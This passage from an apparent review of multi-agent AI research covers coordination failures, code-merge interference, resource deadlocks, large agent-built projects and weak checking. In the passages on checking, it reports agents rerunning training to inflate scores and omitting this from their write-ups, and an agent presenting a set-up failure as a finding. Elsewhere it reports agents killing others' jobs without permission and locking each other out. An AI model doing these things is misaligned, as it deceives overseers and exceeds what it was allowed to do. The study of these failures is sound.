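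Anthropic has reached a similar view. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The two companies thus agree more than the titles of their 2025 posts suggested, although most of the evidence is experience with their own products, not controlled comparison.

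### The collaboration tax

To measure what a handoff costs, researchers have to compare a team with a single agent that has the same facts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, did this with pairs of agents. They took puzzles meant to be easy for one agent with all the information, and split the information so that neither half was enough to find the answer. For a model $M$ and a task $T$, the collaboration tax is the average score of one copy with everything, minus the average score of two copies that hold half each and can talk:

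$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M,T)$$

Suppose two agents must find an hour when offices in London and Paris can meet. The London agent's calendar is free at 9:00, 11:00 and 12:00 London time, and the Paris agent's is free at 12:00 and 15:00 Paris time, which is an hour ahead. The only hour that works is 11:00 in London, which is 12:00 in Paris. A hasty pair could easily miss it if the Paris agent says it is free at 12:00 and 15:00, the London agent finds 12:00 free in its own calendar and proposes it, and the Paris agent agrees. They would then have booked 13:00 Paris time, when the Paris office is busy. If one agent with both calendars is right in 48 of 50 runs and the pair is right in 33 of 50, the tax is 0.96 − 0.66 = 0.30, or 31% of the solo score.

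Sun and colleagues used 32 tasks of three types. Spatial tasks include finding a path through a maze when each agent sees about half of it. Relational tasks include answering questions about a family tree whose branches are divided between the agents. Constraint tasks include scheduling and logic puzzles. They tested 11 models from seven providers, ranging from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs per model, task and setting. Each pair talked until one agent declared the task finished or they reached 50 exchanges. The solo agent could revise its answer once, because a pair has several chances to revise during a conversation.

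They also ran a useful control, in which one agent received both halves exactly as the pair would have seen them and had to merge them itself. These are the average scores across all 11 models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task family | One agent, information already merged | One agent, both halves unmerged | Two agents, half each | Average share of solo score lost by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
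| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

A single agent merging both halves lost at most 0.05. Dividing the halves between two agents lowered the score by a further 0.10 to 0.27. By this measure, coordination caused 80% to 86% of the total loss, and the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions caused the rest. Across all tasks, pairs scored 28% lower than a solo agent. Only about 4% of conversations reached the limit on exchanges, and excluding them hardly changed the result.

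All 11 models lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks. The scoring may explain part of this. A maze path earns credit only up to its first invalid move, so one misunderstanding about coordinates can forfeit the credit for every later move, whereas a logic puzzle earns credit for each correct cell.

The tax also fell steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score, while two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93, against 0.99 for one copy alone. The figures for weak models are harder to interpret because some of these models struggled even with all the information. GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.58 alone. A long conversation gives such a model more chances to make ordinary reasoning mistakes, and the tax counts those too. Among the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on constraint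 tasks. Splitting information can help these models only because they are not ideal solvers.

Sun and colleagues also paired the weak GPT-4.1-nano with three stronger models. Two copies of nano averaged 0.35, and two copies of GPT-5 reached 0.93. Nano and GPT-5 together averaged 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which agent went first. Both averages are above the midpoint between the two same-model scores, so the strong partner made up for much of the weak one's shortcomings, but they are still well below the score of the GPT-5 pair.

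### Where the conversations failed

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had a language model write free-form descriptions of 700 failed conversations. They sorted these descriptions into 16 clusters and grouped the clusters into four stages, which they call grounding, querying, integration and re-derivation.

Grounding means that every claim comes from something one of the agents can see. In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route from an incorrect map.

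Agents that share information may still fail to query each other, that is, to ask for information they lack. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini working on a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions, but neither ever asked the other for a specific fact. They got 1 of 12 cells right.

Integration means writing down what the agents know between them before deciding anything. A pair of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze skipped this. They agreed on a single step, and then one of them declared the task finished.

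Re-derivation means the partner works through the answer again before accepting it. In another DeepSeek conversation, one agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square and ended the task in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object. In the calendar example, the Paris agent could have caught the mistake at this stage by converting 12:00 in London to its own time and checking its calendar.

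The agents fell short at two or more stages in 67% of failed runs, and at all four in 22%. In 13% of failed runs they met all the criteria, so the scheme doesn't account for every failure. An automatic judge applied the labels. Its agreement with four human experts was good for the first three stages (a kappa of 0.67 to 0.73) and only moderate for re-derivation (0.51).

### What a better prompt recovered

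An agent may skip these steps because it is confused for some other reason, in which case requiring them would achieve little. To test this, Sun and colleagues added four rules to the agents' instructions. Each agent had to cite the source of every quantitative claim, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, and write out the combined state before proposing an answer. Neither agent could end the task until the other had shown that it had recomputed the result.

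With all four rules, pairs recovered about 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 52%. They recovered 27% on spatial tasks, 41% on relational tasks and 53% on constraint tasks, though the last two figures are very imprecise. The researchers then removed one rule at a time:

| Rules in the prompt | Share of the tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| Without grounding | 28% |
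| Without querying | 18% |
| Without integration | 36% |
| Without re-derivation | 10% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that different task families depended on different rules. On relational tasks, the whole gain disappeared without the grounding rule. But the overall figures suggest that making the partner recompute the answer mattered most, and that the integration rule added almost nothing. The weak effect of the integration rule is surprising, because a lack of integration was the best single predictor of the tax in the original conversations. Perhaps an agent that has to recompute the answer must put the two halves together anyway.

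The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper reports an average rise in score of 0.079 in its main results, but only 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439) in an analysis of 31 of the tasks. The starting score of 0.402 is far below the average of about 0.62 for pairs across all 11 models, which suggests that the researchers tested the rules mainly on weaker models. The rules shortened conversations from about 18 turns to 16, but the agents wrote 43% more text.

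The experiment shows that agents often fail to combine information that a single agent could combine easily, and that instructions alone can fix some of these failures. Its percentages don't carry over directly to teams doing real work. The puzzles were small enough for an agent to describe its whole half in one message, which an agent that has read a hundred web pages can't do. But teams doing real work can put files in a shared folder, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those in the study.

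### Decisive facts that go unused

The agents in these puzzles knew that their partner held something they needed. Sharing information is harder when each agent has enough to reach a confident but wrong answer. Psychologists study this situation in human groups using hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone shares favour one option, but the facts that only individuals hold, taken together, favour another.

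Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, with 400 episodes per model. Each group discussed two options in a situation such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted. It succeeded if the better option won a majority. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A single coin toss for the whole group would have been right half the time, so for most models the shared facts misled the group and discussion failed to correct the error.

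For example, suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ada and Bo. All four know three of Ada's strengths and one of Bo's, and each also knows one further strength of Bo's that no other agent knows. If they count strengths equally, each agent begins by favouring Ada, by three strengths to two. But together they know of five strengths for Bo and three for Ada.

| | Ada's strengths | Bo's strengths |
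|---|---|---|
| What each agent sees | 3 | 2 |
| What the group knows | 3 | 5 |

Each agent has read its information correctly, but its private fact doesn't look decisive because Ada is ahead even when the agent counts it. To see that the fact matters, an agent has to consider that the others may have similar facts they haven't shared.

Shared facts also have more chances to come up. If each agent mentions each fact it knows half the time, a fact that all four know has about a 94% chance of coming up ($1 - 0.5^4$), while a fact that only one knows has a 50% chance. When three agents mention the same strength of Ada's, it can sound like three separate pieces of evidence.

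An agent that does raise a private fact then has to persuade others who already agree with each other. Anthropic attributes the failures to agents either never volunteering their private facts or not pressing them once a consensus has formed, which matches findings on human groups. Its scores record only the final votes, so they don't show which is more common. In most of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the group held on to a wrong reading that someone had challenged, which suggests that the second problem is at least common.

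Anthropic built every episode so that the shared facts would mislead, so these success rates don't estimate how often ordinary teams go wrong. In most real decisions, shared and private facts probably support the same choice, and a group that ignores the private ones will still choose well. Ignoring private facts is most dangerous when developers give agents different documents precisely because each may contain something the others lack.

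Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter's unsupported claims would help with hidden profiles but could make the agents easier to deceive. In a separate Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and several models relied too much on the liar. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the situation, and notes that people have courts, reputations and peer review to help them judge whom to trust, while agents so far have no equivalent.

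## Conflicts when agents work on the same code or resources

Agents can spoil each other's work when they act at the same time on something they share, such as a file, a calendar, a budget or a queue for a machine, even if they have every fact they need. The clearest evidence comes from software, because researchers can run each agent's program alone and then with the other's, and see which failures appear only when the programs are combined.

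### Changes that work alone and fail together

Programmers usually work on separate copies of a project and combine their changes later. Git, the most common tool for this, combines two programmers' changes by comparing each copy with the version they both started from. If only one of them changed a passage, Git takes the new text. If both changed the same passage, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide how the passage should read. Git compares only text, so it can't detect when a change in one place makes a change elsewhere wrong.

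Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, illustrate this with a program that looks up prices in a database. In a slightly adapted version of their example, the program starts like this:

```python
def get_price(item):
    return database[item]

def set_price(item, price):
    database[item] = price
```

Agent A has to make the program faster. It keeps a copy of each price in memory (a cache) and deletes the copy whenever the price changes:

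```python
cache = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = database[item]
    return cache[item]

def set_price(item, price):
    database[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)
```

Agent B starts from the same original version and has to let staff change many prices at once. It adds one function, in a new file:

```python
def set_many_prices(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
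```

Suppose agent A adds a cache for a shop's prices while agent B, working in a separate copy of the code, adds a function that changes prices. Each change passes its own tests, and Git merges the two without a conflict. A customer then looks up a lamp that costs 100, and the program stores that price in the cache. When staff use B's function to cut the price to 80, the database changes but the cache does not, so the next customer still sees 100. A's change introduced a rule that any code that changes a price must also clear the cache. B had no way of knowing about this rule because its copy had no cache.

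To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues count the tests that fail on the combined program but on neither change alone. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of tests that fail with one change, and $F_{AB}$ is the set that fails with both, the interference is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|$$

All three sets must come from the same tests. At first the researchers ran more tests on the combination than on the single changes, so many old failures looked new.

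One study got very different results from two kinds of task. In the first, a script changed how 12 functions in Django, a popular web framework, worked while an agent wrote code that relied on them. When GPT-5.5 was not told about the change, its code failed after the merge in 105 of 108 runs. Sending it a short message describing the finished change fixed 89 of those failures. In the second, agents redid 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history, where both changes in each pair had edited the same file. Only one of 834 runs showed any interference. Django's developers had probably already made these changes compatible during review, and the researchers had excluded pairs whose text conflicted. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often parallel agents break each other's code in ordinary work.

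Merge conflicts are easier to count than incompatible changes that merge cleanly. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges for more than 107,000 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub and found merge conflicts in about 28% of them. The dataset has no comparable figure for human developers yet, and its method would miss those incompatible changes.

### What agents gain by talking

A single message from agent A about the cache would have prevented the pricing bug. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents send and use such messages. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two features to the same version of a library, and the researchers checked that one program could contain both. When two agents work as a pair, each sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the library, but can message its partner at any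 time. The evaluation then merges the copies and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent builds both features alone.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

GPT-5 pairs scored 28% whether or not they could send messages, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Messages did reduce conflicts between the agents' edits. When Git alone merged the copies, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. This advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed simple automatic repairs, such as keeping both agents' lines wherever they clashed, because these repairs could fix most of the conflicts that messages had prevented.

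One failed pair was working on a function that groups items in a list. The first agent had to add an option to distinguish capital from small letters, and the second an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The capitalization option should have been off by default, but the second agent listed it as on in a status message, and the first never corrected this. The agents were fairly good at agreeing where to edit, which Khatua and colleagues call spatial coordination, but poor at agreeing what the code should do, which they call semantic coordination.

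The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One announced that it had added a check at certain lines, but the check was missing from the merged program. The other 26% failed because of poor communication, such as an unanswered question. The agents couldn't open each other's copies of the code, so they couldn't check whether a promise had been kept. Letting them read each other's code might prevent many of the broken promises, though probably fewer of the cases where an agent ignored what it had been told.

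In an experiment with 46 tasks from three groups, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would be expected if each extra agent also added a feature, because more features would then have to work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each. At that rate, three features would all work 57% of the time and four 47% of the time. The actual results were lower, so additional agents seem to have caused additional conflicts, but the sample is small.

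These models date from 2025. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 155 tasks, each with two requests from different programmers. In 70 tasks, the two parts must agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. In the other 85, both requests change the same code in conflicting ways. For example, one programmer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, the other wants it in descending order, and both agents replace the same line.

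| Condition | Shared interface | Clashing changes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

Agents unaware of each other scored low on clashing changes partly because the researchers kept only tasks in which two separately correct solutions fail when merged. The more informative results are that telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and that letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subject, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Pairs that took turns, with the second agent able to read the first one's finished code, solved around half of the tasks of each kind. Taking turns avoids many conflicts but loses the speed expected from working in parallel.

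Timing also explains the results of *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), which compared two kinds of coordination software in scripted scenarios. A detector warns agents of a collision, while a planner schedules their work beforehand to avoid one. When $n$ agents rewrote the same file at once, there were $n-1$ conflicts, because every change after the first collided. The detector prevented none of them because its warnings came after the edits. With the planner, there were no conflicts at any team size from 2 to 32. But the planner relied on the script to specify in advance which files each agent would need. On a real project, agents often discover this only as they work.

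### Up to eighty agents build a game

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with much larger teams and no fixed tasks. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview) and three prompts. The first prompt told agents to form teams and work together. The second listed the teams they should form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

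Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. The first was the fraction of pull requests that the group had merged into the main program by the end. A low fraction means that agents wrote a lot of code that never became part of the game, often because it conflicted with other changes and the agents then abandoned it. But a group can easily achieve a high fraction if every agent works in a separate corner, so the researchers also measured code sharing, which is how far an agent works on files that others have written too. If agent $i$ wrote a proportion $p_{if}$ of file $f$, its score is

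$$\text{sharing}_i = \frac{\sum_f p_{if}\,(1-p_{if})}{\sum_f p_{if}}$$

An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0. One that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores $(0.09 + 0.09)/1 = 0.18$, and one that wrote 20% of each of several files scores 0.8. Anthropic reports the median agent's score in each group.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they left most of them unmerged. For both models, the fraction merged fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, but mainly because they barely touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high fraction while also sharing a fair amount of work, so newer models don't always avoid conflicts by working separately.

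The management structure in the prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. Because none of the games were good, the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to a better product. A project whose parts rarely interact might do just as well with agents that keep to their own files, but a game's combat, map and characters have to fit together.

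### Queues and forks

Agents can also get in each other's way when they compete for a resource that can serve only a few of them at a time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that checked up to 30 times a second whether their jobs could run. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Checking often is a sensible way for a single agent to get the next free slot, but instances of the same model tend to find the same solution. When they all check constantly, none gains an advantage and the system is kept busy rejecting requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, although it expects the benefit to depend on the model and its instructions.

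A resource can also go unused because every agent holds part of what another needs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) studied this in *DPBench* using the dining philosophers problem, a classic in computer science. Five diners sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same time, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. In the experiment, each diner was an agent that could pick up either fork, put its forks down or wait. All five acted at once and couldn't communicate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes per model, and also ran a baseline that chose actions at random.

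| Agents | Episodes with a deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 |
| Random choices | 13% | 0.30 |

Every model deadlocked more often than the random baseline, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. But GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all served more meals than the random agents, so fewer deadlocks don't mean that random agents coordinate better. Random agents rarely all reach for the same side at once, but they waste many of their moves.

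The researchers then changed the setup for the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that told even-numbered diners to take the right fork first and odd-numbered diners the left reduced deadlocks from 90% to zero. Under this rule, some neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the one who fails to get it holds no fork, so the diners can't all be holding one fork while waiting for another. Three rounds of messages before each move also reduced deadlocks to zero, but a single round left them at 87%, because all the diners announce their plans at the same time and can't revise those that clash. With ten diners instead of five, deadlocks fell to 10%, because the forks on a larger table are less likely to all be in use at once.

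This last result goes against the usual pattern in shared code, where more agents bring more conflicts. It also shows that we can infer little about a model from its failure rate in one set-up. But unlike most shared projects, the dining problem has a known solution that can be explained in a paragraph.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in a company may work for different employees, each with their own priorities. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that receives everyone's requests with a group of agents, one per person, that can message each other. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models per setting.

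In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a token budget for overnight jobs. In one scenario, four researchers want jobs that would take 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million, so the agents must decide which jobs matter most. In the second setting, four programmers want their fixes merged before a deadline, but only one or two machines can test them. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and its agents must move a routine patient's appointment to make room, then rebook that patient. The first two scores in the table are percentages of the best possible result, and the clinic score is the percentage of urgent cases handled correctly.

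| Setting | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Without messages, the teams sharing a token budget did even worse, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank others' jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, which suggests that teams that interfered less could have scored higher with the same resources.

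Part of the gap comes from agents having different goals rather than from poor coordination. The budget score is the total value of all finished jobs, and an agent that serves one researcher is not told to maximise it. The right instructions closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. These teams did better than the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. At the clinic, stricter instructions about same-day booking raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above a coordinator without those instructions.

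In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user in each scenario makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's context at the time in only 47% to 67% of these episodes, because agents often acted before reading their messages.

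To test this explanation, the researchers reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read everything. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than rerunning the episodes unchanged.

Sometimes agents' tasks conflict, and coordination cannot satisfy everyone. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others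 out, or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent had first locked out the others. A truce usually meant that the agents cleaned up and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest for the fastest version, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

### What held up two large projects

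Developers at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran into several of these problems while trying to build a web browser with hundreds of agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes their first design, in which agents worked as peers, chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting.

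The developers then dropped the lock and let agents read the file freely. An agent's edit failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole browser.

Lin describes the later designs in a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*. The developers first separated the roles, so that a planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether the result was finished. This worked much better, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan was fixed, so the agents couldn't adapt it to what they discovered. Next, the developers had the executor do the planning too. It now had to plan, assign, review, merge and judge, and it began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs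 itself and declare success too early.

In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Each worker takes a single task, works in its own copy of the code, and doesn't talk to other workers. When it finishes, it reports to the planner, including any concerns and unexpected findings. The system ran for a week, peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, and wrote over a million lines of code.

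The developers also removed two bottlenecks. The first was an integrator agent that checked and merged everyone's work. Hundreds of workers had to queue for it, so the developers dropped it and let workers resolve their own conflicts. The second was a rule that every commit be free of errors. Under this rule, one small mistake could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. After the rule was lifted, errors stayed at a low, steady level, and the developers recommend a final pass to clean them up before release.

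Cursor's experience seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that management structure made little difference to the games. This may be because Anthropic only described the structure in a prompt, while Cursor's scaffold built it into how tasks and reports moved between agents. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't be sure. We also don't know how good the browser was for its cost, because Lin reports commits and lines of code but doesn't compare the result with a smaller team's. Cursor never meant people to use the browser and expected its code to have flaws.

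Some of the delays occurred because hundreds of agents shared a single machine, and its disk couldn't keep up when they all compiled the browser at once. In a later run, agents reorganised the browser into many self-contained parts. They then spent far less time waiting for compilation, and the system worked several times faster. However, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that although parallel agents write more modular code than single agents, splitting a program can break it where the modules depend on each other.

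The second project used a much simpler scaffold. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents had no manager and could not message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Agents rarely had to wait for each other because each task had its own lock, whereas Cursor's agents had all needed the same locked file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

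This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which is effectively one large test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it in their own copies and overwrote each other's fixes, so 15 of them added nothing.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the test program could compile more of the files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files, and eventually Claude's compiler could compile all of them. Carlini needed a further search to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed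 together.

Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke existing functions. Carlini added automatic tests that every change had to pass, which helped, but such breakage remained frequent. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's ability. There was no single-agent run on the same compiler, so we can't tell how much of this difficulty came from having 16 agents and how much from the size of the program.

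## Weak checking, spreading errors and shared mistakes

Automatic tests caught some of the breakage in Carlini's compiler. Any long project needs checks of some kind, because small error rates add up. Suppose a piece of work passes through 20 handoffs, each 98% reliable, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that everything goes right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If a checker after each handoff finds and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per handoff falls from 2% to 0.4%. The chance of success over 20 handoffs rises to $0.996^{20}$, or about 92%.

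This calculation can make a long chain look worse than it is, because it treats errors as independent and every error as fatal. In practice errors cluster, since a vague brief can cause many mistakes in one project while a project with a clear brief has none. If half of all projects had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 4% per handoff, the average rate would still be 2%, but 72% of unchecked projects would succeed instead of 67%. Many errors are also harmless or are corrected by a later agent.

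These assumptions about the checker are too optimistic, because a real checker sometimes introduces errors into correct work. If it does this to just 1% of correct handoffs, success falls from 92% to 76%, which cancels about two thirds of the benefit of checking. Adding another checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two checkers that each catch 80% of errors independently would raise success to 98%, but two that miss the same errors would leave it at 92%.

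An error that gets past the checker can also spread. Suppose the Asia worker in the battery project misreads a sales figure. The lead copies the figure into the summary, builds a forecast on it and bases a recommendation on the forecast. A reviewer finds three passages that agree, so the figure looks well supported, although all three come from the same misreading. Kim and colleagues estimated that teams amplified errors 17.2-fold when nobody reviewed the agents' outputs and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator did.

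### Why checkers miss errors

A reviewer often sees the finished work but not what the user asked for. A reviewer that receives only the finished battery report can check its sums and sources, but it will approve a report about large units if nobody has told it that the client sells only small ones. Cognition had some success with a reviewer that did not see the programmer's history, but such a reviewer can still need the user's original request.

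Checkers also tend to test whatever is easy to test. ChatDev's reviewers accepted a chess program because it compiled, which is quicker and easier to check than whether it follows the rules of chess. A numerical score is another easy test, and agents can learn to satisfy it without doing the job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models. The researchers compared the results with an improvement from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. When the agents struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better.

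Such reruns can inflate the reported score substantially. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. A checker that only compares the reported score with the baseline would accept this as progress. By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human paper's gain. This fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for the slower training and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

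The agents' write-ups gave a checker little reason for suspicion. They described the new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them at all. The traces were much more revealing. In its trace, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). In a team, the lead would normally receive only the write-up.

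An agent can also report an honest mistake with confidence. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI gave several models tasks from its own staff's work, including a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have had to look at the unfinished runs to see that the finding came from the set-up. People did the checking in both of Epoch's evaluations, so the results show what kind of report reaches a checker, but not how often a checking agent would believe it.

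Finally, a model may favour its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models preferred their own output to better human work, although none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models may favour a familiar style, or they may miss flaws in their output for the same reason that they produced them. Researchers could separate these causes by asking a model to judge equally flawed work by a different model. In either case, a team whose checker is another instance of the worker's model will probably accept too much flawed work.

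Self-review can still be useful. Cognition's reviewer finds real bugs in code written by another copy of itself. Self-review probably works better for bugs than for questions of judgement, because a reviewer can demonstrate a bug by running the code but can't do the same for a cluttered chart or a weak argument.

### One liar among four scouts

Someone who receives several reports can also check them against each other. Anthropic tested this in its experiment with a lying scout. In each episode, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, whose reports covered overlapping parts of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

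Because the scouts' reports overlapped, the listener could find the liar. Suppose scout A reports that the northern road is fast and scout B reports that it is slow. The listener knows that one of them is wrong, but not which. If scout C then contradicts A about the coastal road, A is the likely liar, and the listener can ignore it from then on.

Anthropic compared the models with a policy that followed this rule and with one that averaged all the reports. Newer models came closer to the better policy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The test is somewhat artificial, since a confused worker does not make false statements at a steady rate. But the weaker models failed even though they had enough evidence to succeed, so they could probably have done better if told to keep track of contradictions.

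Most teams lack such evidence. A lead usually divides the work so that no two workers cover the same ground, which saves tokens but also removes the contradictions that would expose a mistake. In the battery project, only one worker reads the Asian sales tables. To check that worker, the lead has to have another agent repeat some of the reading. If the worker has copied 100 figures and five are wrong, a second agent that rereads ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one error, and rereading 30 raises the chance to 84%. The check works only if the second agent doesn't misread the same figures.

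### Copies that make the same mistake

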